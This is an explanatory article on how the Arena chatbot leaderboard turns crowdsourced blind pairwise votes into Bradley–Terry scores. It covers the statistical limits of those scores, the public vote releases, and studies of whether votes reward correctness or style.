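# Crowdsourced pairwise votes as evidence about chatbot quality and user preferences

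## How blind pairwise voting on chatbots works

In blind pairwise voting, a person reads two chatbots' answers to the same question, without knowing which chatbots wrote them, and picks the better one. The chatbots are large language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. Developers more often test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but tasks such as writing a cover letter or a bedtime story have no answer key, and once a benchmark's questions circulate, they can end up in the next model's training data. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave these reasons in *Chatbot Arena* for building a site where the public supplies new questions and people's preferences replace the answer key.

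That site, now called Arena, is the largest of its kind. LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it as Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023. The first ranking, published in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used one week of votes and placed LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first. In September 2024, LMSYS (2024) announced that the project would move to its own site to give it more independence. The project took the name LMArena, became a company in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the evaluation service, which began in September 2025, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026,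 and that users had by then submitted more than 10 million evaluations. That total presumably includes the separate rankings for images, video, code and other uses. For text alone, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models as of 22 November 2026.

### A single battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user types a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. A user who can't decide after the first answers can keep chatting with both models before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades out of ten because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard, while almost anyone can say which of two texts they like more.

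Voters can choose model A, model B, "tie" or "both are bad". A vote for either model is a decisive vote. LMSYS added "both are bad" five days after the site opened, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Among 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) counted 35.8% for model A, 36.7% for model B and 27.5% for "tie" or "both are bad".

Blind voting depends on voters not knowing which model wrote which response, but a voter can ask a model its name. Arena therefore uses a classifier to find and discard conversations in which the user tried to learn a model's identity. These account for less than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Votes from the site's side-by-side mode, in which users pick the models themselves, do not count toward the ranking.

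Since a redesign in May 2025, users can continue the conversation after voting by asking a follow-up question, which two newly drawn models answer. Both models receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation; after a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the earlier answer from its own side. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes than in first votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The Gemini models recovered some of the loss when the answer they were continuing came from another Gemini model. Follow-up votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues from another model's answer.

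In 2026 Arena added another source of votes by turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting the results on 12 May. Arena doesn't use the battles that users skip, so the remaining votes are all decisive. The prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. Arena also found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the chat. It now estimates both effects alongside the scores and corrects for them.

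### Who chooses the models and who chooses the question

The platform chooses which two models compete in each battle. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, and both models in at least 20% of battles. The other battles can include an unreleased model under a code name. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena raises the chance for new models and those near the top of the ranking. In the site's first year, LMSYS concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar strength, where the order was least certain. As a result, the number of battles varied widely between pairs. By January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and Llama 2 7B in 106.

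To keep this unevenness out of the scores, Arena weights each battle inversely to how often its models appear. If one pairing appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts roughly a tenth as much. This makes the scores less precise, because a few votes on a rare pairing then carry a lot of weight. Arena reported wider margins of error when it improved the scheme in July 2025.

Voters type their own questions before the site reveals anything about the models, and the site draws the models at random. As a result, over any short period, no model gets systematically easier questions than the others in the draw, which is a strength of the design. The site has no similar control over who votes or what they ask, so if half the visitors want help with code, half the ranking is based on questions about code.

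Arena filters its votes. It keeps only a limited number of copies of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has dropped users whose voting patterns look statistically arbitrary. Even after this filtering, the remaining votes are not a sample of any population defined in advance.

### From votes to scores

A table of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, because most models have met only some of the others. Arena fills the gaps with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

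P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs toward 1 as a pulls away from b. Arena publishes the scores on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the same formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 90.9%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. The scale therefore needs a reference point, which LMArena set by fixing the score of an old open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

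The scores are found by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 60 of 100 decisive votes against B, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, and its score is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points, higher than B's. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, the formula puts A 140 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of their battles, even if the two have never met. If they have met and A won only 55%, one score per model cannot match all three results exactly, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

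The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under this rule, a predicted win rate is a share of points (one for a win, half for a tie), and frequent ties pull it toward 50%.

The same update explained why the site had given up its original method. It had begun with running Elo updates, the procedure that chess federations use. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, according to the rule

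new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, a win between equals is worth 16 points. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline. It suited chatbots badly. The final scores depended on the order in which the votes happened to arrive, and LMSYS saw them jump about. A small K would have calmed them but would have kept new models from climbing quickly. For a while LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results, which steadied the ranking but gave margins of error that were too wide.

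LMSYS had the complete history of battles, and most of the models did not change from week to week. It could therefore fit all the votes at once, regardless of their order, instead of updating the scores after each vote. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), if true scores exist, the joint fit converges on them as votes accumulate, but the running updates do not.

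The assumption that nothing changes also applies to the voters and their questions. When LMSYS switched methods, it split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions and was surprised to find the older one ahead by 1,201 points to 1,152, which implies a 57% win rate. People may have preferred the older version. But the two had mostly been on the site in different months, so a change in the visitors or their prompts could have produced the same gap, as could the older version's lack of battles against newer rivals. LMSYS put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well. This made it less likely that a change in the audience alone explained the gap, but LMSYS left the question open.

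### What a gap in scores means

On 22 November 2026 the top of the text ranking looked like this, with the win rates worked out from the formula above.

| Model | Score | Points behind the leader | Leader's implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
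| Claude Opus 4.7 (High), in tenth place | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

A model in tenth place would still win about 46 of every 100 blind comparisons with the leader, so the gap between them is smaller than the ranking may suggest.

Gaps this small take many votes to establish. If two models meet directly n times and every vote is decisive, the 95% margin of error on the winner's share is about 0.98 divided by the square root of n. A 15-point gap gives the stronger model an expected share of 52.2%, so the margin has to shrink to 2.2 percentage points, which takes about 2,000 votes. Even then, the test would miss the difference about half the time, because chance pushes the observed share below the true one that often. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 4,200 votes. For the 7-point gap between first and second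 place, a 50% chance takes about 9,500 votes. In the separate ranking for software and IT prompts, where Arena (2026) had the top two at 1,549 and 1,548 on the same day, the same chance takes more than 450,000.

The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.24 million votes average only about a hundred per pair. The joint fit can still compare two models because it also uses their battles against other models. This is why Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. It also means that a close ranking depends on the formula, since much of the evidence about two leading models comes from battles in which they did not meet. After 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength with well-established scores, a model's score still has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, nearly the gap between first place and tenth.

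Arena publishes a margin of error with each score and uses the resulting intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks, which it calls a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. If two spreads overlap, Arena treats the models as tied. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the public code behind the leaderboard, gives an example that anyone can rerun on votes from mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, entirely above the intervals of the other nine models in the top ten. An earlier preview of the same model had 1,098 points on fewer votes, with an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Its rank spread among those ten models was second to sixth.

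These intervals account only for chance variation in which votes came in from the same crowd asking the same sort of thing. Chiang and colleagues calculated them with a formula that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the votes exactly. No formula of this type can account for people who never visit the site.

### The public vote records

Researchers outside the company mostly use five releases of votes, which differ in size and in whether researchers can read the conversations and tell voters apart.

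| Release | Votes | Period | Models | Text of conversations | Voter identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33k conversations | about 33,000 | April–June 2023 | 20 | yes | yes |
| 55k | 57,477 | released May 2024 | 64 | yes | not stated |
| Battle log | 1,799,991 | 24 April 2023–14 August 2024 | 129 | no | yes |
| 100k | 106,134 | June–August 2024 | not stated | yes | not stated |
| 140k | 135,634 | 17 April–25 July 2025 | 53 | yes | none among the key fields; session code only |

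The 33k set was the earliest of these. Arena described it as conversations from more than 13,000 users, each with an anonymized user code, so votes can be grouped by user as well as matched to text, though users averaged only two or three votes each. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) counted 32,980 comparisons after removing duplicates. The 55k set was the training data for a public contest to predict votes, with $100,000 in prizes. LMSYS (2024) advertised conversations with over 70 models, while Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, reported 64. The higher number may include models from the 25,000 conversations that the organizers held back for testing.

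The battle log is by far the largest. For each battle, it lists the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the prompt and the answers, and flags for code, mathematics and refusals. It also has seven tags for the kind of difficulty a prompt presents, such as a need for specialist knowledge or creativity. LMSYS had one language model assign all seven after the fact, so that a tag means the same for a prompt from 2023 as for one from 2024. The log doesn't include the conversations, so a researcher can see that somebody preferred one model to another on a hard programming question in German, but cannot check whether the preferred model's program worked.

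The 140k set, by contrast, includes the full conversations. A session code links the votes within one continuous chat, but LMArena's list of key fields includes nothing that would link one person's votes across separate chats. The set also has no demographic data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) treats the language of the prompt as the only available sign of which group a voter belongs to.

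The releases also overlap. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the 100k votes cover the last months of the battle log, and the 33k conversations date from its first months. If a study of the log agrees with a study of a smaller set from the same period, both may be counting some of the same votes. The public records do not reach the present. As of April 2026 the 140k set was still the latest release, and together with the log it amounts to roughly a fifth of the votes behind the November 2026 text ranking. According to its announcement, Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards for the years in between, but that archive holds scores rather than individual votes.

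Any study of individual users depends on the voter identifier in the log, which distinguishes users only roughly. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the identifier comes from the voter's network address, the number an internet provider assigns to a connection. LMSYS ran each address through a hash function, which always turns the same address into the same meaningless code. The code hides the address but still links the votes that came from it.

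Everyone in a household or an office may share one IP address, and mobile networks and universities can put far more people behind a single address. Two flatmates with opposite tastes then look like one voter with inconsistent preferences. It is at least as easy to count one regular visitor as several occasional ones, because the same person may vote from home, from work and from a phone, or the provider may change the address overnight. We cannot tell from the log which error is more common. LMSYS also told users apart by address, so its own user counts call for the same caution. The 90,051 users whom Chiang and colleagues reported in January 2024 are best read as 90,051 addresses.

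## What one score per model can and cannot represent

One score per model works only if win odds multiply along a chain of pairs. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, then under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C six times for every loss. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* calls this the product rule. It follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

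The product rule is stricter than ordinary transitivity, which requires only that if most voters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most also prefer A to C. A bare majority for A over C would satisfy transitivity here but break the product rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so one can test the rule by adding the log-odds around a loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that one score per model can match a table of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds around every such loop sum to zero.

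Voters as a group can violate transitivity even when each voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores for the three are equal, so they predict an even split in each pairing when the actual split is 2 to 1.

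### Mixed voters and the choice of opponents

Disagreement among voters can distort a ranking even when majority preferences form no cycle. Suppose 60% of voters rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and everyone votes accordingly. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C every time because both groups prefer B. If each pair meets equally often, B wins 70% of its battles, A 60% and C 20%. The Bradley–Terry model turns these results into the following predictions.

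| Battle | Actual win share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B ranks first, 53 points ahead of A, because it beats C more often than A does, even though most voters prefer A to B. Without C on the site, only the 60–40 result between A and B remains, and A leads by 70 points, although no voter has changed their mind.

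Either order of A and B is defensible, because A is the favorite of most voters but the last choice of the rest, while B is nobody's last choice. When voters disagree, adding or retiring a weak model can reorder the strong ones. The published scores don't show that the order of A and B depends on C, and the platform and the developers decide which models are in the pool.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result behind this example. When all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their average win share. This is the same order as under the Borda count, an election method in which candidates earn points for their position on each ballot. Arena's weighting makes rare pairings count about as much as common ones, so the result should describe its ranking fairly well.

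The Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters voted for C over B, B's average win share would drop below 60% and A would come first. Arena's blind voting makes such misreporting harder.

### Hidden context and strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a vote but does not enter the score, such as who the voter is or what standard they applied. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the mention annoys 80 of 100 students, who each lose one unit of benefit, and helps the other 20, who each gain ten. The mention does 200 units of good and 80 of harm, but it loses the vote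 80 to 20.

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can use such votes to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited votes. They also found that the votes do give the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, so scattered differences of taste are fairly harmless. The votes are most likely to mislead when a minority cares a great deal about something that the majority mildly dislikes.

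The same problem arises when developers use votes as training data. They often train a chatbot using a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score each answer, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters favored helpful answers in half the comparisons and harmless ones in the other half. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52%, and the one trained on both did so for 25%. That last figure reflects an unintended compromise, which came from pooling two standards without recording which one each rater had used.

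A partial remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range flags answers on which the votes conflicted. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary requests for help fell from 68% to 66%. This method doesn't need labels for the two standards, but someone has to decide that caution is the right response to disagreement.

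### What pairwise votes cannot identify

Groups of voters with very different preferences can produce identical pairwise results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one electorate, 60% of voters rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. In both, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairing 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is alphabetical. If people try the top three models, everyone in the ten-group electorate finds their favorite among them, but 40% of the divided electorate finds the three they like least.

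We cannot distinguish these situations using only the pairwise totals, however many votes there are, but we could using several votes from each person, if enough people cast them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a criterion, local stability, for when a list of top models leaves out too many people. A list of k models is stable if no more than 1/k of voters prefer any one excluded model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is a third of voters. In the divided electorate, the top three of a, b and c fails the test because 40% of voters prefer f to all three.

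To test whether Arena's ranking might fail too, they simulated voters based on the 140k release. They took the 20 highest-ranked models, fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated voters whose preferences varied around one of those rankings. When the variation was small, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With moderate variation, only the top five was unstable, and with wide variation, every list was stable. Each simulated voter had one fixed ranking tied to one category, while a real visitor may ask for both code and poems. The simulation therefore makes such failures plausible on Arena but doesn't measure how common they are.

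Their own ranking methods kept every list stable in the simulation. But each voter has to judge more pairs as the list gets longer, and the platform has to choose those pairs based on earlier answers, so the methods cannot run on votes that Arena has already collected. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a single list of k models, it allows up to about 16/k of voters to prefer the same excluded model. For a top ten, that fraction is more than 1, so the guarantee sets no limit.

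Pairwise votes also don't show which models appeal to the same people. Suppose two models are near-copies, a third is very different, and every pairing splits 50–50. If anyone who likes one copy also likes the other, a choice among all three would give the copies about 25% each and the third model 50%. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each would get a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard model of choice where people's liking for each option follows a normal distribution, pairwise choices like those Arena collects can never fully determine how these likings are correlated, while choices of the best of three can.

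Even voters who agree can produce a misleading ranking if some differences are harder to notice than others. In an example by Xing, everyone would, on reflection, put A above B and B above C. B's advantage over C is obvious, while A's advantages over both are subtle. A therefore beats each of the others only about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit again puts B first. These win rates closely resemble the 60%, 60% and 100% from the divided voters above, and one cannot tell from them whether the cause is disagreement or inattention.

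More votes of the same kind would not settle the matter, but other measurements might. Xing looked at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Their response times gave some information about size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays, and slow answers can have many causes, but a voting site could easily record how long people take to decide.

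### Tests of the product rule on Arena's votes

Xing tested the product rule on the 55k release. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a part that runs in loops. The loops accounted for 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held and any loops came from chance. Fewer than 1 in 100 simulations produced a share that large.

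The rule fails, but only slightly. Using single scores lost about 0.003 bits per vote, compared with the one bit carried by the outcome of an even contest, and some of that loss was noise. No single trio of models stood out as a cycle. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence against the rule fell just short of statistical significance. Because the votes mix many people and prompts, the result does not show that inattention was the cause.

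*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested a more specific prediction on the battle log's 1.8 million votes. Two versions of one model tend to share strengths, weaknesses and tone. Much of what makes a vote unpredictable, such as whether the voter likes that tone, then affects both answers equally and cancels out. The few remaining differences should decide the vote more reliably, and the better version should win more often than the scores imply. To test this, the study sorted pairs by how closely the models were related before looking at any votes, and added a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

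log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

In the study, k is 1 for unrelated models. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. The main estimates use only decisive votes.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | k | 95% interval | k with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
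| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, is a good example because voters compared its two sizes so often. The larger model won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against the same other models implied that it would win 60.3%. The gap between them is 105 rating points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the indirect results.

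The effect persisted when the study separated code from other prompts, gave each model a new score every week, or left out each model's first weeks on the site. The 140k release, which has newer models and far fewer votes, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ clearly from 1, though each alone is uncertain.

When two models' answers were worded similarly, votes between them tended to be more decisive than their scores imply. In the 140k release, similar wording predicted this effect so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In the older 100k release, similar formatting was the better predictor, and knowing which models were related still helped. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both. These are correlations, and related models write alike for the same reasons that they share other traits, so similar wording may be a sign of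 the cause rather than the cause itself. The findings count against a simple version of Xing's explanation, in which voters overlook the small differences between near-copies. That would make votes between near-copies less decisive than the scores imply, but they were more decisive.

### Ties

Near-copies also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions of one model, against 35% between unrelated models. Dropping ties could thus make relatives look more decisive than they are, while counting ties as half wins could hide a real effect. A formula published by Roger Davidson in 1970 treats ties as a third outcome. If d is the difference between two scores on the log-odds scale, then a win for A, a win for B and a tie have probabilities in the proportions

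e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 1, two equal models tie a third of the time. If A has 4-to-1 odds among decisive votes, the proportions become 2 to ½ to 1, so A wins 57% of battles, B wins 14% and 29% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give A 71% of the points, or odds of 2.5 to 1. On the Elo scale, the gap would shrink from 241 points to 159. Davidson's formula keeps the 4-to-1 odds and estimates the frequency of ties separately.

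*Similar Models, Broken Odds* used this formula to let related models differ both in how often they tie and in how decisive their other votes are. The multiplier for versions of the same model was 1.21 when "both are bad" votes counted as ties and 1.43 when only ordinary ties did. This choice made little difference to the multipliers for different sizes (1.23 and 1.26) and for models from one lab (1.13 and 1.14).

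### What changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for family relationships between models barely changed their order. In the battle log, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. No two close relatives swapped places. The correction did predict new votes from the same period better, but nearly all of the improvement came from how it handled tied votes. A correction estimated on the 2024 log did not demonstrably improve predictions of which model would win among the 2025 models.

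Developers often want to know how much a new version of a model improves on the old one, and the ranking tends to understate the difference. With about 260 direct votes between the two versions, the estimated win rate would typically be within 3 percentage points of the true one. Votes comparing each version with other models would leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many there were.

The study also tested three-way choices, which Arena does not offer, with four language models as judges of answers to 200 Arena prompts. When a near-copy of one answer was added, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the theory predicts. Much of this effect disappeared in comparisons within the same prompt. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling different prompts can produce the same pattern. Human voters might also choose differently from these judges.

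### Lotteries and portfolios instead of a ranking

If one ranking cannot represent voters who disagree, a site could instead publish a probability for each model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* builds on a voting method that produces such a set of probabilities, called a maximal lottery. In a game where two players each pick a model and a random voter decides the winner, a player who picks using these probabilities leaves the opponent no choice that can be expected to win more than half the time.

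For the 60–40 voters above, the maximal lottery picks A with certainty because A beats both B and C, and it still picks A if C is removed. For the three-way cycle, it gives each model a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two, so a developer cannot change other models' chances by submitting duplicates. The models with positive probability form a top tier, and the method doesn't rank the models any further.

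The method is sensitive to small changes in opinion. If the share of A's supporters fell from 51% to 49%, the lottery would switch from A to B. It also picks A when 40% of voters like A least. The study therefore proposes robust lotteries, which set the probabilities to make the worst result in any group of voters as good as possible. In the example with the 40% minority, a fully robust lottery would pick A and B equally often. In each group, it would win 25% of votes against that group's favorite, whereas always picking A would win none against B among the 40%. Among all voters, however, the robust lottery would lose to A, with 45% of votes.

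The study applied both methods to votes from the 140k release, grouped by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served language and slightly worse in the best-served ones. A similar pattern appeared in HUMAINE, a set of votes with demographic data.

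The study's evidence that languages disagree about particular models is weaker. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn, had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. If two models were evenly matched in every language, chance alone would produce opposite majorities about half the time. The study also picked these five pairs from 253, and some of the majorities rest on very few votes. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Claude Opus 4 among Chinese prompts is based on five comparisons.

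A robust lottery also needs labels for the groups it protects, and someone has to decide which groups count and how much the majority should give up for them. A person choosing between two models gets no direct answer if both are in the top tier.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single overall ranking with a small portfolio of rankings. They grouped votes from the 140k release by language and type of task, fitted 389 rankings to these groups, and looked for a few that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21%.

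The comparison favors the portfolio because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings fits it. A ranking with large gaps between its scores, together with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote without describing anyone's preferences. Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair, which they attribute to conflicting groups. But ordinary unpredictability could produce the same figure. If the better model won 64% of the battles in every pair, 72% of votes would cancel out even with no lasting differences between voters. They did find larger gaps between scores within languages than in random groups of votes. However, they judged each language's ranking on the same votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of the better fit may be chance.

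## Whether votes track correctness or presentation

A score can summarize the votes well and still favor clear answers over correct ones. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can see which chatbot's answer is clearer but may not know which is correct. To learn whether votes track correctness, researchers have to compare them with an independent standard, such as an expert's judgment or a fact-check.

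### Experts re-judging Arena's battles

For their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then the top model, and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, chose the better answer without knowing which model had written it. They looked up facts with tools such as search engines and took three to five minutes per battle.

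Users and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so two judges who both tended to pick it would often agree even without reading the answers. Against Llama 2 13B, users picked GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert picked it 89.4% of the time. If both had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed in about 75% of battles, slightly more than the 72.8% in which they actually agreed. The table below repeats this calculation for each pair of judges, assuming that every judgment named a winner.

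| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

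With at most 160 battles per opponent, each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 5 to 7 points. The comparison shows that the public can tell a much stronger model from a weaker one. It is weak evidence that any particular vote is right, and it included no models as close in quality as today's leaders.

Agreement between users and experts also means different things on different questions. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on movie recommendations. Users and experts will agree when one program runs and the other crashes, because the better answer is obvious, but they may disagree about two reasonable movie lists without either being wrong. We can't learn much from either case about questions whose right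 answer the voter can't recognize. To study those, we need battles between two well-written answers, one of which is false.

According to Chiang and colleagues, the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts without a single right answer. They attribute most of the remaining disagreement between users and experts to users' mistakes, including factual errors that users overlooked. How much these mistakes affect the ranking depends on whether they favor particular models. Random mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between scores. The users' win rate for GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 13B corresponds to a lead of 254 points, and the first expert's to a lead of 370, but GPT-4 Turbo is ahead in both cases. But if voters overlook errors more often in confident or well-formatted answers, models that write that way can overtake more accurate ones, and collecting more votes will not correct this.

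### Raters who overlook errors

One way to test whether votes track correctness is to plant mistakes in the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of confident wording by varying the assertiveness and complexity of generated answers. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the assertive wording also distorted their judgments of which errors the answers contained. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false claims and inconsistencies. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training a model on such preferences makes it more assertive. Today's models are much stronger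 than those of 2023, and their mistakes are probably rarer but harder to spot, so the size of these effects may have changed.

People still favored long answers in a more recent study of a different voting site. For its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), Scale AI asked users of its chat application to compare the model they were talking to with another model chosen at random. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other one (a token is a word or part of a word) won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. These results show what users like, but the longer answers may also have been more accurate.

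In the harshest review of Arena votes, Surge AI re-read 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly explained that the rectangular pan is nearly twice as large. In another example, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Surge sells the work of human raters to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are poor. It does not explain how it picked the 500 votes, who re-judged them, or whether those people knew the original result. It also doesn't say whether they could choose a tie. If they had to pick one of the two answers, random choices would produce about 50% disagreement, so the 52% Surge found would mean the votes were no better than coin flips. If they could choose a tie, and did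 so as often as Arena's voters do, random choices would produce about 66% disagreement, so 52% would mean the votes carried some information. Surge also gives no data for its claim that voters spend only two seconds on an answer.

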